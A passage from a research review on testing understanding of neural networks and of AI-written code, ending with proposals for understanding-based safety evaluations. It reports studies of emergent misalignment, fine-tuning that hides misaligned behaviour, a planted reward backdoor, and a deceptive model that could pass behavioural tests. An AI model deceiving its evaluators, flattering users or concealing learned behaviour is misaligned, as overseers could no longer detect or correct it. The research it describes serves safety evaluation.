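The researchers also studied induction, in which a model predicts "Dalloway" after "Mrs" because "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in the text. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35 per cent of the model's performance. They then revised the account, for example by letting the relevant heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the score rose to 86 per cent. Some of this gain probably reflected a real discovery about the model. But most of the revisions let information flow through additional pathways, which left less of the network for the test to replace.

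### Accounts that include everything

Hubinger (2023) points out the extreme case in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a post on making understanding a safety standard. A researcher could claim that the whole network is relevant to every behaviour. Causal scrubbing would then have nothing to replace, and the account would pass without explaining anything.

In a reply under the post, Redwood Research described two remedies it was trying. One penalises larger accounts, where size is the number of dimensions of the model's hidden state that the model uses according to the account. The other tests the account against an adversary, who looks for parts that are unimportant according to the account and tries to change the model's predictions by adding them back.

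The adversary catches omissions that a good score can hide. Suppose that on some set of prompts, part P adds 8 points to the model's score for the right answer, part Q adds 2 and part R takes away 2, for a total of 8. If an account names only P, the researchers can scramble Q and R, which removes their effects. The total is still 8, so the account gets full marks despite missing two parts. If the adversary puts R back, the total falls to 6, which exposes the omission. Redwood Research gives a realistic example, in which some parts of a model suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those parts only make the model's performance worse.

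The penalty deals with Hubinger's example more directly, but someone has to decide how much performance gain justifies an extra dimension. The reply says that the two remedies don't answer every concern. Accounts that include too much occur in practice. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested published circuits, which are sets of connected parts that supposedly carry out a task. For two of them, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

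Neither remedy helps if two features always occur together in the data. If every text that mentions a doctor also mentions a hospital, researchers can mistake a hospital detector for a doctor detector, and their account will still pass the test. They need texts in which only one of the two appears, just as testing the adder required inputs that didn't all differ by three.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented on Redwood Research's post that the work's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterward. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside a model larger than a toy. Another commenter replied that accounts of small models doing modular (clock-face) arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test. It isn't obvious how low a score has to be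 before an account counts as wrong, and one of the researchers admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers.

### Building curve detectors by hand

Researchers can also test an account by building the mechanism it describes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for part of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, each responding to curves at a particular orientation. After studying the network's weights, the researchers concluded that these detectors combine signals from simpler neurons that respond to lines and edges.

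They then made their own version by writing a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers according to their explanation. They did not train a network or copy the original weights. This is much like the re-creation test that Bieger and Thórisson proposed. A person who could say only that the network combines edges into curves would not know what weights to write.

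The researchers showed both networks drawn curves in a range of sizes and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded in approximately the same way as the natural ones. Curves suit this comparison because, as *Curve Detectors* notes, they are easy to generate artificially.

The match is good evidence that the explanation is enough to build a working curve detector. It is weaker evidence about what curve detectors do for the rest of InceptionV1, because later layers may depend on responses that drawn curves don't reveal. To test that, researchers have to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the handmade ones and measure how well the network still recognises photographs.

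A successful copy also can't show researchers what they missed. The earlier researchers understood many of InceptionV1's curve detectors well enough to build them, but they hadn't found them all. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the network with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into features that may be spread over many neurons. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and weren't apparent from individual neurons.

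### Mappings that make any account fit

Variables spread over several neurons are a problem for interchange interventions too. Researchers have to choose which activations to swap, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that if they choose wrongly, they may miss a structure that exists.

Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds x + y + z and another holds x + y − z. Half the sum of the two neurons is x + y, which neither holds by itself, and half their difference is z. For the original input 1, 2, 3 the neurons hold 6 and 0, and for 4, 5, 6 they hold 15 and 3. To swap x + y, the researchers convert each pair of neuron values into x + y and z, which gives 3 and 3 for the original input and 9 and 6 for the other. They replace the first 3 with the 9 and convert the result, 9 and 3, back into neuron values of 12 and 6. If the network reads its answer from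 the first neuron, it returns 12, as predicted, whereas copying only that neuron from the other input would have given 15.

In a real network, nobody knows the right conversion in advance, so researchers train one. If φ is a reversible mapping from activations to a new set of variables, then

activations after the swap = φ⁻¹(φ(original activations), with the chosen variables taken from φ(other input's activations)).

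The training adjusts φ until the network's outputs match the account's predictions as often as possible. Because this is again a search, the method shares a weakness with editing facts. In the example, φ was linear, meaning it only added, subtracted and scaled. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, but the theory behind the method doesn't require this.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that every possible answer can be produced from each layer, and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then perform the computation that the account attributes to the network. It can identify both inputs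 from their activations, compute what the algorithm would return after the swap, and produce activations that make the network return it.

The researchers also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The account they tested was that the model detects the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task.

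A perfect score with such a mapping is therefore no evidence that a trained model works as the account describes. When the mappings were restricted to linear ones, the largest model came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained, so in this experiment the test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers can find it with limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, one account stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, even with a flexible mapping. This was apparently because the mapping was too small. But in the sentence experiment, the 100 per cent score was on swaps that the researchers hadn't used in training, so holding back data is not enough protection.

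Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that a network uses but stores in a more complicated form, while allowing any mapping lets every account pass the test. Researchers have not agreed on a limit between these extremes. They can at least decide which mappings to permit before they start and try the same procedure on a network with random weights, which serves the same purpose as an edit at a random location.

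### What steering can establish

Steering, which Wang and Veitch used to make a model more truthful, is a simpler change. Researchers add fixed numbers to the activations to push the model towards some behavior, such as refusing requests. If the model then refuses more often, that alone doesn't show that they have found where it represents refusal.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this goes too far. Successful steering shows only that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested. The model may not use that direction when it refuses without steering, other directions might also work, and the effect might not hold for a new kind of trick question. The added numbers may also affect several concepts at once. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction worked on quite different prompts, left other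 behaviour unchanged, and combined with the rest of the model's computation as the account predicts.

They also checked 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how claims are worded than of how many findings are wrong.

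An experiment with eight machine-learning researchers and engineers shows that steering a model can require little understanding of it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked them to correct two faults in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Text written on a picture could override what the picture showed, and replacing a man with a woman could shift the predicted job to a lower-status one. The participants used sliders to strengthen or suppress components of the model's activity.

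All eight participants corrected both faults. One fixed the problem with writing on the fourth attempt, without recognising what was wrong or which component caused it. Only one participant correctly understood what the sliders did. The participants could see each result immediately and try again. Both faults were easy to spot, and each correction was for a single picture, so the experiment doesn't show that the participants could have corrected the model in general.

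Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give more weight to practical success. They propose judging an explanation by the decisions and changes it makes possible outside interpretability research. A finding does well if it leads to a precisely described action that someone has shown to work. The action should also outperform ordinary methods such as rewording the prompt or retraining the model, work in varied settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

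These are demanding standards for a modification, and the comparison with ordinary methods is especially useful. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and retraining often controlled language models better than methods based on their internals. They also say that practical applications provide evidence that a finding reflects how the model works, but this doesn't always follow. One of their examples of a well-validated action is Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts, which works almost as well in layers that don't seem to hold the fact. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success in a practical test is evidence about the mechanism only if the test rules out other explanations for that success.

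### Whether an estimate supports a particular change

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), published in September, has a more modest aim, which is to test whether researchers know enough about a mechanism for one particular use. It sets out three kinds of task. Each task fixes the model, the information available, the permitted actions, the rule for choosing between them and the way the result is scored. Researchers supply an "observer", a method that estimates something about the model, and the benchmark scores both the estimate and the action it leads to.

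In the control task, a program repeatedly adjusts a network's activations to bring some quantity to a target, using the observer's estimate of the remaining distance. If the observer's reading is off by 0.2 from the start, the program can stop with the reading on target and the real quantity still 0.2 away. Erramilli trained 12 small networks in which two features had an extra effect when they occurred together. An observer that could represent this joint effect reduced the total error by 29 per cent compared with one that couldn't. In networks without the joint effect, it gave no reliable advantage. A more accurate account of the mechanism therefore led to better control, although the two observers also differed in the direction of their adjustments.

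The safety tasks leave the network unchanged. The observer ranks requests or pieces of code by risk, and a fixed number of the riskiest get blocked or checked. In one task, an AI assistant receives requests to read or delete files, some of them unauthorised. An observer that used the model's activations separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, but its scores didn't reflect that an unauthorised deletion does more harm than an unauthorised reading. Its average loss was 3.33. Weighting its scores by severity made it slightly worse at separating the two groups but cut the loss to 2.16. The model's own output scores, weighted the same way, reduced the loss to 1.74, almost the best possible result, so this task didn't require looking inside the model.

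The effect-prediction tasks are closest to a modification test. One uses GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The observer must choose which attention heads to disable so that the model's preference for the right name falls by a given amount, such as one point. An observer that accounted for how groups of heads interact predicted the average effect of disabling them 19 per cent more accurately than one that added up the heads' separate effects, but it was not reliably better at choosing which heads to disable.

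The reason is that an average hides variation between prompts. If the target is one point, a change that always lowers the preference by one point is perfect. A change that lowers it by zero on half the prompts and by two on the rest has the same average but misses by one point every time. Erramilli separates the two sources of error:

loss = distance of the average effect from the target + extra loss from variation between prompts.

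Even an observer that knew every average exactly would have picked the best set of heads in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli then trained an observer to predict the loss itself. In a new test with a target of one point, its choices had an average loss of 0.89, compared with 1.09 for an observer trained on average effects and 1.00 for leaving the model alone. With a target of half a point, leaving the model alone was better than following either observer's choices. On Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, training on the loss again produced better choices than training on average effects, with an average loss 9 per cent lower.

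In an earlier test on GPT-2 small, more detail about how pairs of heads interact made no reliable difference to the choices of the observer trained on losses. Predicting the right quantity mattered more than describing the mechanism in more detail. A good score is evidence that the observer can choose well among the available changes, but researchers could get one by fitting a formula to measured effects, without knowing what any of the heads does.

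## Developers tested on code that an AI wrote for them

A developer who uses AI coding tools can be responsible for a change that works without being able to say how it works, like a researcher who relies on a fitted formula. Group B's proposals were evidence of what its programmers understood because they had to work out the proposals themselves. If an AI tool proposes the change, a good result may reveal little about what the person who submits it understands.

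Several recent experiments have tested what developers understand about code that an AI wrote for them. The participants used GPT-4o and other outdated models, so the much stronger tools of late 2026 could have larger or smaller effects.

### Working changes and knowledge of the program

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students had half an hour for each feature and worked on the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot. After each one they took a quiz about the program, with questions on which file needed changing, how existing functions worked together, and what would happen if someone removed a piece of code.

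The students passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 automatic tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their quiz scores averaged 48 per cent with Copilot and 52 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the quiz. Among students using Copilot, those who passed more tests didn't reliably score higher on the quiz.

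With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a point or two on the quiz. The order was also fixed, so the students already knew the program better by the time they used Copilot. This may explain part of their improvement on the tests and may have hidden a drop in understanding.

In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe*, Anderson, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) set a harder task for ten advanced students with some industry experience. In sessions of up to three hours, the students had to repair user registration in a web application of about 35,000 lines, which meant changing five files. Five students could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other five could use only the web. Afterwards, the students answered questions about the program and sketched how its parts fitted together, and the researchers rated their understanding.

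| Understanding | Succeeded with ChatGPT | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

ChatGPT may have made up for some of what the people with medium understanding didn't know. But if two of those six were going to succeed whatever tools they had, there was a one in five chance that both would be in the ChatGPT group. The researchers also rated understanding after the task, so finishing it may have improved the rating. Anderson and colleagues warn that ten participants are too few to attribute the higher success rate to AI.

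In the recordings, one developer misunderstood ChatGPT's correct advice and changed the wrong function. ChatGPT kept repeating the advice until the developer saw the mistake, and the developer then finished the task. Another developer gave ChatGPT a piece of code. ChatGPT misidentified it and recommended calling it directly, which the developer did. This developer later spent an hour on the resulting error, asking ChatGPT questions based on the same misunderstanding, and never finished. Both developers had medium understanding, so whether they passed depended partly on whether ChatGPT was right.

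### Testing developers without the AI

An examiner can see more clearly what a person understands by taking the AI away before the test. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two short programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. Everyone could search the web, and the assistant could write the complete solution if asked. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

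The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Its effect size of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010) implies that the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points out of 27. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

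The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them on their own. For example, a developer who left out the word `await` could get a warning that Python had never run the function. Shen and Tamkin think that dealing with such errors taught people to debug. They hadn't planned to compare types of question, though, so this result is more tentative than the overall gap. Nobody had to change a program in the quiz, because they left out questions that required writing code. They reasoned that people can easily correct small slips with a search or an AI tool.

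Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested people on code they had just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers made sure the finished code worked, then planted four faults in each piece, such as a swapped plus and minus sign, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults without other tools or help. They didn't know in advance that the researchers would test their understanding, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

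| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching | Share of found faults that people said they remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59% |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

People found 11 per cent more faults in their own code than in the code they had produced with AI, and spent 20 per cent less time searching. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 21.7 per cent less time per fault in their own code (plausible range about 1 to 38 per cent, p = 0.043). Using AI had saved about ten minutes of programming time per task, but people spent half a minute longer looking for faults in the code they had produced with AI, and about one person in three missed an extra fault. That trade-off is worthwhile for a small exercise,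 but perhaps not for software where a single fault could do serious harm.

Memory may account for much of the advantage. From the figures in the table, people found about 36 per cent of the faults in their own code without remembering the original, compared with 53 per cent in the AI-written code. Someone who remembers a line has no need to work out what is wrong with it, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they understood the AI's code better. An examiner could reduce the effect of memory by waiting a few weeks before the test.

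Finding a fault differs from repairing it, and few experiments on code comprehension ask people to change the code. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, counted the tasks in studies published up to March 2026. Thirty-seven studies used comprehension questions, and 30 had people work out a program's output. Only four had people extend the code, and four had them fix a bug.

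Arvan and colleagues also compared several measures with the judgement of five experienced engineers, who ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. Among 44 students, the time taken to predict a program's output matched the engineers' ranking best, with a correlation of 0.86. Time was usually a better guide than accuracy. The study compared pieces of code, not people, and didn't include modification tasks. If the result also holds for people, a quiz that counts only correct answers could miss a loss of understanding that makes developers slower but not less accurate.

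### Extending the code later

A fifth experiment did use a modification test. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a limited chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended the game, with only the limited chatbot to help. The extensions included adding a reset button and letting a player win by occupying all four corners.

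The agent users had met more of the original requirements but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They still extended their games about as well as the chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out, since the agent users started with better code but understood it less well. After adjusting for how well the first version of each game worked, the researchers found that the chatbot users did better on the extension.

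A modification test on someone's own code is therefore partly a test of the code. To compare people, an examiner should make sure they all start with working code, as Oertel and colleagues did. Even then, one person's code may be easier to change than another's.

The agent users did worse at recognising their code and saying what it was for, but there was no clear difference on questions about what would happen if a particular line changed. Those questions may have been too easy, or working with an agent may still teach people how a program behaves. If it does, an explanation test would exaggerate the agent users' loss of the knowledge needed to make changes.

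### What developers who understood more did differently

People who used AI differed greatly in how much they understood. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 12 developers who let the AI write all the code, came to rely on it to do so, or had it do their debugging averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. Another 12, who asked about concepts or had the AI explain the code it wrote, averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the developers without AI. Whether people pasted in the AI's code or typed it out made no notable difference, so slowing down was apparently not enough to improve understanding.

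Checking the code seems to have mattered too. In Qiao and colleagues' study of students using Copilot, the eight who did best on the quiz switched from writing code to inspecting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The higher-scoring students spent 8 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the lower-scoring ones spent 24 per cent. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who kept more of the AI's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find each fault.

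These habits may be signs of ability rather than causes of understanding. Seven of Balepur and colleagues' agent users accepted at least some changes one file at a time, and they averaged 78 per cent on the questions about their code. The six who sometimes let changes through without reviewing them averaged 62 per cent. But the first group had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment, with 71 per cent against 60. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to check changes or ask for explanations, so they cannot establish whether doing so helps.

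### What help the test allows

When someone uses an AI tool to modify a program in a test, a pass is evidence about the person and the tool together. An examiner who wants to test the person has to decide what help to allow and enforce that limit.

A ban on AI is difficult to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in a second pilot, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Even an honest participant can get help by accident. One developer in Anderson and colleagues' group without AI twice opened an AI-written overview in a web search. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone the limited chatbot during the extension partly because they thought a complete ban would be hard to enforce.

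If the examiner allows a tool, it helps to know how often the tool passes on its own. If it passes 60 per cent of the time when someone just pastes in the instructions, for example, a person who understands nothing can pass at least that often. Even if people who understand the program pass 90 per cent of the time, an examiner who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a person understands it can raise that to at most 60 per cent after a pass.

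Examiners can choose tasks that the AI tool can't solve by itself. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could solve both of their tasks alone, so a correct program was no evidence that the developer had learned Trio. Oertel and colleagues asked people to write a calculator that turned percentages into grades. Given only the description, their AI model failed on the first attempt in all ten trials, so people had to contribute something to get a working answer, even if only a better prompt. Examiners would have to recheck their tasks whenever the tool improves.

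Evaluators could also let people use AI for the change and question them afterwards. Qiao and colleagues suggest short oral exams in which students explain a function, identify possible side effects and respond to an imagined change in the requirements. Such an exam would have exposed the student who passed all 13 tests by pasting, without making that student write the feature by hand.

### Testing overseers with their tools

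Someone could object that testing people without AI tools is artificial. Developers and others who oversee AI-written code will almost always have them at work, so an employer should want to know how well they do with them. An employer who tests without the tools might reject someone who uses AI very effectively and favour someone who happens to remember a library's commands.

This is a good argument when the question is whether a person and a tool can do a job together. The test should then include the tools the person will use. The result applies only to that combination, because the same developer might do worse with a different model or when the usual one is unavailable.

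The argument for allowing AI during the test is weaker when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A tool that gets a program wrong may repeat the error when asked to check its own work, and the developer who lost an hour to ChatGPT's mistake couldn't correct it by asking ChatGPT more questions. An overseer needs some knowledge that doesn't come from the tool. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, studied 21 developers and, according to Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. But the developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with questions about the code and with transfer tasks, so they would have passed a test that allowed AI.

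The five experimental designs therefore suit different purposes.

| Experiment | What people did | What an examiner could use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Added a feature, then answered questions about the program | Whether someone who makes a working change also knows the program |
| Anderson and colleagues | Changed a large program while researchers recorded them | How a person and a tool succeed or fail together |
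| Shen and Tamkin | Learned a library, then took a quiz without AI | Whether using AI during training leaves people knowing less |
| Oertel and colleagues | Looked for planted faults without help | Whether people can check code they have just produced |
| Balepur and colleagues | Extended their own code without the agent | Whether people can maintain the code when the agent is unavailable |

An examiner could find out what an overseer adds to a tool by leaving the tool in place and including some cases where its advice is wrong. The advice in the other cases should be good, because an overseer who rejects everything is as little use as one who accepts everything. One successful developer in Anderson and colleagues' study didn't believe ChatGPT when it correctly said that an error came from registering an e-mail address already in the database. The developer added lines to show what the program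 was doing, saw that ChatGPT was right and fixed the code. Someone who checks advice this way should do well in both kinds of case.

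## Requiring developers and overseers to show they can correct an AI system

A company that trains a language model may not know why the model behaves as it does, even if the training worked, much as a developer who submits code written by an AI may not know why the code works. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the 2023 post by Evan Hubinger discussed earlier, proposed that evaluators check how well a model's developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it", in addition to testing the model's behaviour.

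Hubinger worried that a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test. Evaluators would have to outwit a capable adversary to catch it, which could be harder than finding a way to train models that don't deceive people. If developers have good reasons to expect a model to be safe, evaluators can examine those reasons instead of relying only on the model's behaviour. Hubinger would keep the behavioural tests and tighten the requirements for understanding as models become more capable.

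It was very unclear how a developer could demonstrate such understanding, so the post sets two requirements for any test. The test should not favour any particular method, because the best methods may change and because people are more likely to accept a standard that leaves the choice open. Causal scrubbing doesn't meet this requirement, since it accepts only one form of explanation. A test should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger wasn't sure that anyone had yet understood a model that well, so there was no example to base a pass mark on.

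### Removing a behaviour by deleting training data

In a comment under the post, Hubinger suggested a modification test. Evaluators pick a behaviour they have found in the model, and the developers must remove it by deleting training data and retraining, without adding anything. A complete version would also check for side effects.

Suppose a model flatters its users. Developers would normally fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of frank replies. They only need to know what a frank reply looks like, because the training algorithm calculates which weights to change. Developers can therefore pass the test without knowing where the flattery came from. If they are only allowed to delete training data, they have to work out which documents caused it.

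*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows how little understanding it can take to repair a model by fine-tuning. Epifano trained a model on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. This produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. About 28.5 per cent of the model's coherent answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. A short round of training on correct medical answers reduced this to 2.4 per cent. The same number of training steps on ordinary chat, which required no diagnosis, reduced it to 14.9 per cent.

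Fine-tuning can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained further on harmless data stopped giving misaligned answers to the standard questions, but still gave them when a prompt resembled the original harmful training data.

Deleting bad training data worked much less well than correcting it. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical answers before training, the misalignment rate was 26.8 per cent, and deleting half gave 26.3 per cent. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered the rate to 19.5 and 14.1 per cent, respectively.

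Epifano knew exactly which answers were bad, but deletion worked poorly because enough of them remained to teach the behaviour. In a similar experiment, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on 5 per cent of 5,900 bad answers made it about as misaligned as training it on all of them. A test that limits how much data developers can delete may therefore fail those who have correctly identified the cause.

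Paulo and colleagues also show why an examiner should compare the developers' choice with a random deletion of the same size. Their model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the most influential examples weren't simply the ones that looked most harmful. The most influential examples also differed between models, so developers can't rely entirely on what they learned from an earlier model.

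These researchers had chosen the harmful data themselves. Developers who start from an unwanted behaviour and have to find its source have had less success. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. According to Epifano, for six of the seven behaviours studied, this worked no better than removing random documents. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had drawn out behaviours the model had already learned, in which case the source may not have been in the fine-tuning data.

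Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports similar difficulties with Gemini. In Epifano's summary of its preliminary results, two of three unwanted traits survived when the researchers dropped the prompts that seemed responsible. The traits disappeared when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with another model's.

Deletion can work when the cause is concentrated in a few places. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), researchers trained a small model by rewarding some of its attempts, and secretly gave extra rewards for answering one nonsense word with another. Leaving out the attempts that earned the extra rewards lowered their measure of this behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen attempts had no effect in any run. This shows that the data-removal test can detect a correct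 diagnosis, although the researchers didn't have to diagnose the cause, because they had planted it.

### The cost of training again

A commenter objected that nobody can retrain a leading model without some of the data if training it once costs nearly as much as any institution can afford. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive to carry out literally, but expected that someone could find a good approximation. Developers may also need several attempts, each with its own training run.

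The experiments above greatly reduced the cost by repeating only the last part of training, but this can't remove anything a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find information about weapons of mass destruction, then trained models from the beginning without it. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to chance and preserved useful abilities. The classifier could find these documents by their subject, but documents that teach a model to flatter people may have no subject in common.

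### Predicting what a deletion will do

Researchers measure a smaller version of this skill in training data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's output. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), calculated as follows:

1. An attribution method gives every training document a score for its effect on some output, such as how often the model flatters people.
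2. Researchers draw many random subsets of the documents, all the same size. The predicted result for each subset is the sum of its documents' scores.
3. They train a model on each subset, often several times, and measure the actual output.
4. They rank the subsets by predicted result and by actual result. The LDS is the correlation between the two rankings, usually averaged over many outputs.

Perfect agreement gives 1, and a method with no predictive value scores about 0. If there are no ties, then

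LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of subsets. Suppose there are four documents, A, B, C and D, with scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The table uses invented results for all six pairs.

| Documents kept | Predicted effect | Predicted rank | Flattering replies after training | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 1 | 30% | 2 |
| A and C | 10 | 2 | 34% | 1 |
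| A and D | 9 | 3 | 22% | 4 |
| B and C | 6 | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| B and D | 5 | 5 | 12% | 5 |
| C and D | 3 | 6 | 10% | 6 |

Four of the pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4. The LDS is 1 − 24 ÷ 210, or about 0.89.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training it 400 times on different subsets of the data. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. MAGIC traces an output back through every step of training, so it needs a detailed record of the training run. EK-FAC and TrackStar need only a single saved version of the model, which makes them easier to use on large models, but their predictions are much less accurate. For EK-FAC, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.295, so its predictions accounted for only about 9 per cent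 of the variation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 for another method on an even smaller language model, after a wide search for good settings.

A low LDS can also come from randomness in training, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this, using ordinary correlation instead of ranks:

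measured score = true score ÷ √(1 + λ ÷ R),

where R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variation due to chance divided by the variation due to the choice of data. In their experiments with an image-recognition network, λ was typically 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with five runs per subset. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39 and the limit about 0.96. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-run method with between a half and a fifth as many training runs. That helps, but researchers still have to train many models, which is why they calculate the LDS only for small ones.

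With a larger model, researchers can make a single deletion and compare it with a random one. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. They then retrained the model without the top 10 per cent of those tokens. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent.

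A high LDS isn't enough to show that developers could pass Hubinger's test. A random half of the data will usually contain about half of the documents that teach any given behaviour. Developers trying to remove the behaviour may have to delete all of them, and the experiments on bad advice suggest that the last few can matter a lot.

Adding up scores also misses effects that depend on combinations, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates. Suppose a model learns to flatter people only if it sees at least one of documents A and B, and at least one of documents C and D. All four documents are equally important, so they get equal scores, and every pair has the same predicted effect. But the model doesn't learn flattery from A and B alone, or from C and D alone, while it does from any of the other four pairs.

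It also isn't obvious whose understanding the LDS measures. Developers could follow a program's ranking and delete the right documents without knowing why those documents had their effect. Hubinger thought success would be real evidence of understanding, but wasn't sure whether the data-removal test was sufficient or necessary as a safety standard.

### Predicting how a model will generalise

An examiner could instead ask developers to predict how their model will behave in situations that weren't in its training. This takes less compute than retraining the model and seems closer to what people want to know, which is whether the model will do something dangerous later. Hubinger had three objections.

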